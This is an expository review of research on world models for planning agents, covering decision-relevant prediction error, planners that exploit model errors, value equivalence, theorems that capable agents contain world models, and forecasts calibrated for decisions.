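MuZero's search normally favours actions that its policy network considers likely. To test the model alone, He and colleagues removed this guidance and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, the unguided search failed completely. It worked far better with the game's true rules, so errors in the model largely caused the failure. The guidance therefore also keeps the search among actions whose outcomes the model can predict.

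He and colleagues did not compare MuZero's loss with one that also predicts pictures, so the poor generalisation may not come from training on value. They suggest that models trained with other losses might generalise better from limited data because those losses give them more to learn from.

### Two models with the same error

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how much it matters which predictions are wrong. An agent on an eight-by-eight grid had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Six numbers described what the agent needed to know: its position, the key's position, whether it was carrying the key and whether the door was open. Another six described distractions, such as a colour and two wandering objects.

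Wang and colleagues made 48 artificial models by adding different amounts of random error to the true rules. Two of them had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The first had errors only in the distractions and reached the goal 97% of the time, as often as a perfect model. The second had most of its errors in the relevant numbers and reached the goal 37% of the time.

To capture the difference, they define decision-relevant prediction error as

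(1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)²,

averaged over starting states and actions. Here ŝₜⱼ and sₜⱼ are the predicted and true values of number j after t steps, H is how many steps they measured, and the weights wⱼ are zero for distractions. They set the other weights by how much a change in each number altered the value of the situation, but equal weights worked just as well.

They then added seven neural networks trained on recorded moves. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.84 for decision-relevant error and −0.25 for total error. Most of this pattern comes from the artificial models. The planner also guaranteed part of it, because it looked up exact values using only the relevant numbers, so errors in the distractions could not affect its choices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions depend on decision-relevant information by definition, so their experiment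 is more useful for measuring how misleading total error can be.

Small relevant errors were also harmless, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest square. Success began to fall only when errors often put the agent's predicted position in the wrong square, and it fell further when the planner looked more steps ahead.

### Training on what matters

The obvious next step is to train models mainly on the relevant numbers, but this made the neural networks worse.

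| Training | Recorded moves | Success | Total error | Decision-relevant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors equal | 20,000 | 75% ± 3 | 0.145 | 0.076 |
| Extra weight on key and door events | 20,000 | 79% ± 7 | 0.128 | 0.043 |
| Less weight on relevant numbers | 20,000 | 40% ± 4 | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| More weight on relevant numbers | 20,000 | 35% ± 10 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Relevant numbers only | 20,000 | 4% ± 4 | 0.102 | 0.011 |
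| All errors equal | 12,000 | 70% ± 5 | 0.355 | 0.383 |
| All errors equal | 4,000 | 47% ± 1 | 0.187 | 0.125 |

The network trained to predict only the relevant numbers had the lowest error by both measures but almost never reached the goal. Wang and colleagues explain that its predictions drifted away from anything in its training data. The network took all twelve numbers as input, so as it predicted further ahead, its input included its own predictions of the distractions, which it had not been trained to make.

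Giving extra weight to the moments when the agent picked up the key or opened the door produced the best result, but the improvement over ordinary training was within the margin of error. Neither error measure ranked the seven networks correctly. Both had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so networks with larger errors tended to do slightly better.

A world model can have a low average error and still fail on a rare event that the task depends on. Wang and colleagues trained a separate network on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average error was small for every relevant quantity. But when the agent reached the key, the network predicted a value of only 0.19 for "carrying", and the planner treated the door as passable only at 0.5 or above. Every path to the goal that the planner simulated was therefore blocked, and the agent wandered on the near side of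 the wall until time ran out. The agent never succeeded with this network, although the network's total error matched that of artificial models that succeeded 97% of the time.

Designers also need to know what is relevant before they can put weight on it. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this from data by learning a value function and measuring how much the estimated value changed when they altered each number. The method gave about 40% of the weight to distractions, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error. Adding just one distraction, the colour, to the list of relevant numbers weakened the correlation across the artificial models from −0.98 to −0.45.

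Which details are distractions also depends on the task. In a second task, the colour showed which of two squares was the goal and which was a deadly hazard. A model with errors in the colour succeeded 97% of the time on the first task but only 82% on the second. Another model, with a slightly larger total error in a different distraction, stayed at 97%.

### Planners that find the model's mistakes

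The errors described so far don't depend on what the agent plans. But a planner picks the plan with the best prediction, so it tends to pick plans that the model overrates. This is called the winner's curse, and it gets worse as the planner compares more plans. Suppose 100 maintenance schedules are all worth −5, and the model's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking schedule will seem to be worth about 0. With 10,000 schedules, the best-looking one will seem to be worth about +2.7.

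In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) observed the effect in published world models that predict features of images rather than values. In one task, an agent had to get through a door in a wall. The planner drew 300 sequences of actions, kept the 30 that the model predicted would end closest to the goal, drew new ones similar to those, and repeated this. After 11 rounds, its plans worked on 56% of problems. After 30 rounds they worked on 39%, and after 60 on 28%, while the predicted results kept improving.

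Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. The researchers traced the worst cases to faulty training data, in which the recorded positions moved half as far as the agent did in the pictures. The model therefore underestimated how far some actions would carry the agent, and the planner chose actions that were much too large. Retraining on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%.

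*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) proves that mistakes of this general kind are almost unavoidable. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. If an agent can vary its policy continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all equal. This remains true even if the agent considers only policies close to the best.

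Many of these reversals may be too small to matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also ask when a model can avoid reversals larger than some tolerance ε. Let δ be the largest error in the probabilities the model gives to what happens next, and scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. No reversal larger than ε is possible if the planning horizon is at most

½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of a reward that comes one step later, relative to one that comes now. A rougher rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), so for the same ε, planning ten times as far requires the error δ to be a hundred times smaller.

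High stakes also shorten the safe horizon. Suppose a model leaves out a 1% chance of a crack, so δ is 0.01, and the engineer wants no reversal larger than 5 units. If single-step rewards range over 20 units, the safe horizon is about 5.6 steps. If they range over 2000, it is about 1.2 steps, which hardly allows for planning. The formula covers the worst case, and a particular model may be safe for much longer.

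### Spotting a false prediction

Researchers say a world model hallucinates when it predicts a future that looks realistic but departs from what would really happen. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that the main cause is sparse training data. They trained a model on video from 200 simulated tasks and found that it sometimes misread the scene from the start, ignored the agent's actions, or predicted impossible events, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a score.

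Hansen and Wang also devised three warning signs of poor predictions, including how much the model's predictions vary when it repeats the same one. Each sign had a rank correlation with prediction quality of about 0.80 in magnitude. They then let an agent seek out situations that triggered one of these signs. On ten new tasks, 50 such attempts per task raised the average score from 0.276 to 0.325. The same amount of expert data raised it to 0.362.

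Tian and colleagues had less encouraging results, as none of the scores they tried could reliably separate plans that would fail from plans that would work. The two studies used different models and signals. Hansen and Wang also measured the correlation on recorded behaviour, whereas Tian and colleagues examined plans that a search had selected because the predictions looked good. A warning sign may therefore work well in ordinary use but fail when a planner is searching hard.

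Repairs face the same difficulty. *MEND* (2026) proposes finding the suspicious parts of a predicted scene and moving them towards valid ones, or saving the flagged predictions for further training. That should help when the scene itself looks wrong. In nearly all of Tian and colleagues' failing plans, though, the model predicted a final scene as realistic as a real picture, but the planned actions would not have led to it.

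Tian and colleagues' remedy checks whether a plan's actions match the predicted states. A small network estimates the total movement between two successive predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match it. This raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76% without retraining the model, but did not significantly help planners that rarely failed in this way.

Other methods keep the agent close to its data. *SAFER* (2026) lists some of them, such as comparing the predictions of several models, simulating only a few steps beyond a real state, or subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model's prediction is uncertain. The agent then misses any improvement that lies outside its data. As with the hot stove effect, it may never learn that an option it avoids is safe.

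### How to judge a world model

These results bear on a current dispute over how to evaluate world models. Many researchers score them on how realistic their videos look, or on whether the videos follow instructions and obey physics. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed this work in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* and found that papers sometimes claim more for a model than their tests can establish. They accept that video quality is the right test for a model meant to generate video. For a model meant to control a robot, they want to know whether it ranks policies correctly, whether planning with it improves results, and how easily a planner can exploit it.

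Their strongest argument is that a model can predict what usually happens next without predicting what would happen if the agent did something else. Suppose the engineer has always stopped a machine when it made a loud noise. A model trained on her records could learn that silence follows loud noises, and produce convincing recordings of that sequence, but the model would be useless for deciding whether to keep the machine running. To test for this, researchers have to try different actions from the same starting point.

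In Hansen and Wang's results, models with better predictions generally led to higher scores. This gives some support to a possible defense of video scores, that realistic models are often useful too. But training on recordings of people playing gave clearly better predictions than training on an expert program's moves, and both scored 0.362. That comparison used only three attempts per task, too few to settle the matter.

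Tests of final success don't measure the model alone, because success also depends on the planner, the reward estimates and the rest of the system. An agent can also succeed despite errors. On the wall task, a single long search often ended in a bad plan, but when Tian and colleagues let the agent replan, with a shorter search each time, it succeeded 88% of the time without their check and 89% with it.

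Yu and colleagues are right that a claim about decisions needs evidence about decisions, but success on a task is evidence about that task only. On Wang and colleagues' first task, the model that predicted colour wrongly did as well as a perfect one, and no number of further trials on that task would have revealed the fault. Listing the model's error for each thing it predicts would have revealed it before anyone gave the model a task in which colour mattered.

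## How many goals a model must serve before it has to be accurate

An error in a model may be harmless in one task but matter in another. If the model must serve enough tasks that differ in the right ways, only the true model is adequate for all of them.

### Value equivalence

An agent that plans with a model repeatedly works out how good a policy is, one step at a time. Each step is a Bellman update:

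T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)].

In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call a model value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if it gives the same updates as the environment for all of them. An update sets a state's estimated value to the expected reward for the policy's action plus the expected value of the next state, which is taken from the current estimates and discounted because it comes later. An agent that uses only those policies and value functions will plan equally well with the model or the environment.

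Suppose that running a noisy machine for another hour leaves it undamaged 90% of the time, worn 9% and wrecked 1%. The engineer values these states at 0, −10 and −2000. Her colleague keeps a stock of small parts, and gains 50 units if the machine is worn and nothing otherwise.

| Model | Sound | Worn | Wrecked | Engineer's average | Colleague's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 90% | 9% | 1% | −20.9 | 4.5 |
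| No worn machines | 98.95% | 0% | 1.05% | −20.9 | 0 |
| No sound machines | 0% | 99.45% | 0.55% | −20.9 | 49.7 |

All three models are value equivalent for the engineer, even though one contains no worn machines and another contains almost only worn machines. But any model that gives her the right average must put the chance of a wreck between 0.55% and 1.05%. That range is narrow because the stakes of a wreck are so high, while the other two probabilities can vary almost freely.

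Only the true model gives both the engineer and the colleague the right average. The colleague's average is right only if the model predicts that 9% of the machines will be worn. The engineer's average is then right only if the model predicts that 1% will be wrecked, which leaves 90% sound. Two value functions are enough for three states because the probabilities must sum to one. With n possible next states, it takes n − 1 value functions.

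Those value functions have to be independent. A manager whose payoffs were double the engineer's would not rule out any more models, because a model that gives the engineer the right average also gives the manager the right one. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model that is value equivalent for some value functions is value equivalent for every weighted sum of them. A hundred similar tasks may therefore require no more accuracy than one. The model also has to predict the results of every action, so the set must include policies that together try each action in each state. As the set of policies and value functions grows, the range of value-equivalent models can only shrink, until just the true model remains. If the designer's software cannot represent the true model, it may not be able to represent any value-equivalent model.

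When a model can't represent the truth, its designer has to decide which errors to accept. Suppose a small model must give "worn" and "wrecked" the same probability. Maximum likelihood, the usual training method, picks the probabilities that make the recorded data most probable. It would set both at 5%, which makes the expected loss from running on 100.5 units. Setting both at 1.04% gives the engineer the correct expected loss of 20.9 units, although it badly understates the probability of worn parts. In Grimm and colleagues' experiments on three simple control tasks, models trained for value equivalence mostly led to better policies than models trained by maximum likelihood, especially when the models were small.

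### Deciding how much to learn

Even a value-equivalent model may be too much for an agent to learn. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, let the agent settle for an approximate one. They measure its error, d, by the largest squared difference between its Bellman updates and the true ones, over every state and every stated policy and value function. The agent looks for the simplification that carries the least information about the environment while keeping the average error within a tolerance D:

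R(D) = min I(M*; M̃), subject to E[d(M*, M̃)] ≤ D.

M* is the true environment, M̃ is the simplified one, and I is the number of bits of information that M̃ carries about M*. This is a rate-distortion problem, the same kind that programmers solve when they compress a photograph and accept some loss of detail.

In each round of learning, the agent does the following:

1. It works out the best simplification, given its current beliefs about the environment.
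2. It draws one possible environment from those beliefs and simplifies it.
3. It follows the best policy for the simplified environment.
4. It uses the results to update its beliefs about the true environment by Bayes' rule.

Arumugam and Van Roy describe an environment made up of many smaller ones, where the nth offers rewards of at most 1/n. A standard method would try to learn all of them. If there are 100, the last 50 together account for at most 13% of the available reward, so an agent with a high tolerance for lost reward can ignore them.

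Over K rounds of H steps each, the agent's expected loss compared with perfect play is at most

√(Γ K R(D)) + 2KH√D,

where Γ is an upper limit on the squared expected loss in a round divided by the number of bits the agent learns in it. The first term is the price of learning, which falls as the tolerance rises. The second is the price of having settled for an approximation. With rewards between 0 and 1, rounds of ten steps and a tolerance of 0.0001, it allows a loss of 0.2 per round for as long as the agent keeps going. Adding policies or value functions to the stated set never lowers R(D), so an agent with more goals may need more bits, and never needs fewer.

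Arumugam and Van Roy assume that a limit Γ exists and leave the proof to later work. Their agent also keeps complete beliefs about the true environment and works out each simplification from them. This reduces what it has to learn from experience, but not the memory or calculation it needs. However, the payoffs don't distort its beliefs, because they affect only what it tries to learn next.

Researchers can also leave the beliefs exact and limit how closely actions depend on them, as Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) do in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*. They simulated an agent choosing among three options, with a penalty for each unit of information that passed from belief to action. With a small penalty, the agent chose each option in proportion to its chance of being the best. With a moderate penalty, it always chose the option with the highest average.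 With a very large penalty, it chose at random, although its beliefs were unchanged.

### What training actually puts into a model

Value equivalence determines which models would be good enough, but not which one training will produce. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested this on a world model similar to DreamerV3, a published design. The model's input was images that depended on four slowly changing quantities and on a much more conspicuous distraction. A linear formula could recover the four quantities from the images with an R² of about 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. After training, Vakalis measured how well a linear formula could recover the same quantities from the model's internal state.

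When the model had to predict a single value, a fixed weighted sum of the four quantities, the R² for all four was 0.10. It learned the weighted sum itself moderately well (R² = 0.49). When it had to predict all four quantities, the R² for them was 0.765. The two versions also encoded the target differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how many values the model had to predict.

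In a second experiment, Vakalis varied the number of independent weighted sums in the target, which the paper calls the supervision rank, and left the rest of the design alone. The model learned as many of the quantities as there were sums, from one to four. Giving a single sum more weight in training did not lead the model to learn a second quantity, so raising the stakes of one task did not substitute for adding another. The same pattern appeared when the model learned through the component that predicts value, although it recovered the quantities less well, and the count held for the average of three training runs rather than for each.

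Vakalis does not take this as evidence against value equivalence, which allows for any number of value functions. The number of goals required also applies only to what the model does not learn in another way. In another environment, where every image plainly showed all four quantities, the model learned them by learning to reproduce the images, and a single reward was enough for good control. Models could also remember, for at least a while, a cue that had disappeared. They could infer from a sequence of movements something that no single image showed, as a person can infer friction from the way an object slides.

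A model can also miss something that its data would let it learn. In one environment, Vakalis hid a number that a simple formula could recover from the sequence of observations. None of five models learned it, because keeping track of it would have reduced their prediction loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added the number itself as a target, one model learned it well, with an R² of 0.78. Another memorised its training examples until the new target had ten times the weight.

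### What a capable agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start instead with an agent that already succeeds at many goals and work out what it must have learned. They prove that anyone who can give the agent enough goals can reconstruct the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices.

Suppose a robot will run 100 noisy machines, and its goal is to make one of two predictions come true: at most k machines will be wrecked, or more than k will. It must commit to one prediction with its first action, and it can't affect the chance of a wreck. If that chance is 1% for each machine, a competent robot picks "more than k" when k is 0 and "at most k" when k is 1 or higher. The k at which it switches, divided by 100, gives the probability of a wreck. Payoffs can't explain the switch, because the questioner sets the goals and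 success counts equally whichever prediction the robot picks. By contrast, someone who watched the engineer stop her machine could not separate her credences from her payoffs.

The theorem covers agents whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for every goal with up to n successive steps. If P is the true probability of some transition, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

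√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The bound tightens as the goals get longer, but slowly for rare events. For an optimal agent and a 1% chance of a wreck, it is 1.4 percentage points when n is about 100, which is more than the probability itself, and still 0.45 points when n is about 1000. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not learn some rare transitions. They also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next step alone without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

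The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and with probabilities that never change. It also assumes that the agent never acts at random and can get from any state to any other. That last condition excludes irreversible disasters, so the robot's wrecked machines would have to be replaceable. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which broke one of the theorem's conditions, but the reconstruction still worked well as long as they did well on average.

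Later papers relax the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and to environments they only partly observe. But the goals still refer to the hidden states, so an agent may achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) requires competence only on average over a fixed range of tasks, and concludes that the agent has a partial world model.

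In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) also requires the agent to do well only on average, and states its goals as bets on future observations. Bets at even odds show which outcome the agent thinks more likely, but not how likely. At even odds, a robot should bet against a noise coming from a crack whether the chance is 1% or 40%. To find the probability the robot assigns, someone has to offer it a choice between betting on the crack and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance until the robot switches. Nayebi also proves that a successful agent must remember whatever distinguishes two histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

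Nayebi stresses that the agent has to draw only the distinctions that the goals test. The theorems are therefore less surprising than the phrase "general agents contain world models" suggests. The goals in the proofs are close to direct questions about each probability, so an agent that does well on all of them must encode those probabilities in some form. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem does not show whether the agent uses this information to plan. A robot that is very good at a hundred ordinary factory jobs may never have faced goals like those in the proofs, so the theorems don't guarantee that it has an accurate estimate of how often shafts crack.

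### New goals and old data

A single goal can narrow a model through its data as well as its loss. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained world models on recordings of experts pursuing one goal, then tested them on different goals in the same environment. In one training task, the expert pushes a T-shaped block into position, while one of the new tasks requires the agent to move around without touching the block. The new tasks use familiar positions and actions, but in combinations that were rare in the recordings.

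An expert who is far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so a model can predict the recordings well even if it ignores the action it receives as input. When Nam and colleagues varied that action, the predictions changed less in situations where the experts' goal had tightly constrained their actions.

Some of the failures on new goals came from misreading the images. To exclude these, Nam and colleagues gave some models the true positions of everything in the scene. These models supported planning as well as before, or better, when the new goal only required moving through free space. They did worse when the new goal required contact with objects, and their prediction errors were often ten to a thousand times larger than on the original task.

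These models were trained to predict images, image features or positions, and none used a loss based on value. The experts' goal still influenced what they learned, through the recordings. A designer who wants a model to serve many goals therefore needs data from many kinds of behaviour, as well as a loss that covers more than one kind of payoff.

### Useful percepts and true ones

Perception researchers have a similar dispute about the senses. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman compares perception to an interface. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) explains that this interface hides complexity irrelevant to an animal's aims. Hoffman argues that because natural selection favors only what helps animals survive and reproduce, it need not make their perceptions true.

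Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues support this with what they call the Fitness Beats Truth theorem. *n Walks in the Fictional Woods* (2023) describes the setting, in which an animal with fixed senses and fixed payoffs must choose between territories. According to *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), a "truth-first" animal uses its senses to build the most likely model of the world, while a "fitness-first" animal uses them only to maximise its payoff. The theorem shows that fitness-first animals drive truth-first ones to extinction.

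The engineer's problem shows how this can happen. She would keep the machine running if she acted only on the likeliest cause of the noise, but she would stop it if she averaged over all the causes. The credences she uses in that average are accurate, so the theorem shows that acting on the likeliest hypothesis alone is a mistake, not that false beliefs are better than true ones. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) goes further and calls the basic result circular, because evolution favours whatever improves fitness.

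Hoffman's case is stronger for percepts than for beliefs. Suppose a creature needs moderately salty water and can have only two percepts. It does best if one means "drink" and the other means "don't drink", even though the second covers both water that is too fresh and water that is too salty. The creature's senses are then value equivalent for drinking.

In *Flexible Goals Require That Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues replied that this depends on having a single goal. A stick that makes good kindling may make a poor weapon, yet it looks the same to someone who wants a fire as to someone who wants to fight. In their evolutionary simulations, one perceptual system had to serve several independent goals, and the difference between useful and true percepts disappeared as the number of goals increased.

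Their argument assumes that the goals are independent and that perception does not change when the goal does. If perception could change, a creature could have a separate interface for each goal and no need for a true picture of anything. Even with fixed senses, a creature with more goals needs to be accurate only about what those goals depend on. If it also wanted very salty water for preserving fish, it would have to tell that water from fresh water, but it would have no use for the water's colour.

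Adding goals may also fail to remove errors that are useful because of how they affect other individuals. In *Evolving useful delusions*, simulated agents with false ideas of their payoffs cooperated with their neighbours. An agent that began to see the payoffs accurately could do better for a while by exploiting the others, but the false ideas benefited the group.

### Accuracy for a stated class of decisions

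A forecaster rarely knows every decision their forecasts will inform, but may know what kinds of decision to expect. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), Zhao, Kim and colleagues worked out how accurate the forecasts must be in that case. Forecasts are fully calibrated if, among all cases given the same probabilities, each outcome occurs as often as those probabilities imply. Full calibration is impractical when there are many possible outcomes, because the amount of data required grows exponentially with their number.

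Zhao and colleagues ask for less. Let ℓ be a user's loss, δ a rule that picks the best-looking action from the forecast, Y the real outcome and Ŷ an outcome drawn from the forecast. Forecasts are decision calibrated for a class of users if

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ)] = E[ℓ(Y, δ)]

for every loss in the class and every rule that would suit somebody in it. In other words, users who rely on the forecasts lose what they expected to lose, on average. If the class includes every possible user, this is the same as full calibration. If users choose among a limited number of actions, the data requirement becomes manageable, and Zhao and colleagues give an algorithm for correcting forecasts that fall short.

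Decision-calibrated forecasts can still be crude. Suppose a quarter of the factory's machines are old. Cracks cause 4% of the noises in old machines and none in new ones, while worn parts cause 9% in both. A program that forecasts a 1% chance of a crack and a 9% chance of a worn part for every machine is decision calibrated. But if stopping a machine loses 50 units, everyone who relies on the program will run every machine and lose 20.9 units on average. Stopping the old machines and running the new ones would lose 13.2.

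*Omnipredictors* (2022), by Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, sets a standard that the crude program fails. It compares forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the shaft is cracked, with a class of rival rules, such as "stop the old machines". A program is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in a stated family, a user who treats its forecasts as true probabilities does nearly as well as the best rival rule for that loss. In the factory, forecasts of 4% for old machines and 0% for new ones would match any rule based on age. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of losses, forecasts meet this standard if they are calibrated both overall and within the groups that the rival rules can pick out.

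An omnipredictor lets learners that can't compute an exact posterior keep belief and value largely separate. The designer trains it before anyone has chosen a loss, and each user applies their own payoffs afterwards. But it is guaranteed only to do about as well as the best of the rival rules it is compared with. If none of those rules uses the pitch of the noise, the forecasts can ignore pitch too, even if a high whine nearly always means a crack.

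Both standards also assume that the user's action does not change the outcome. This holds for the colleague who orders a spare shaft, because the order does not affect whether the shaft in the machine cracks. A robot that decides how hard to run the machine does affect this, so it needs to know how likely a crack is at each speed, including speeds it has never tried.
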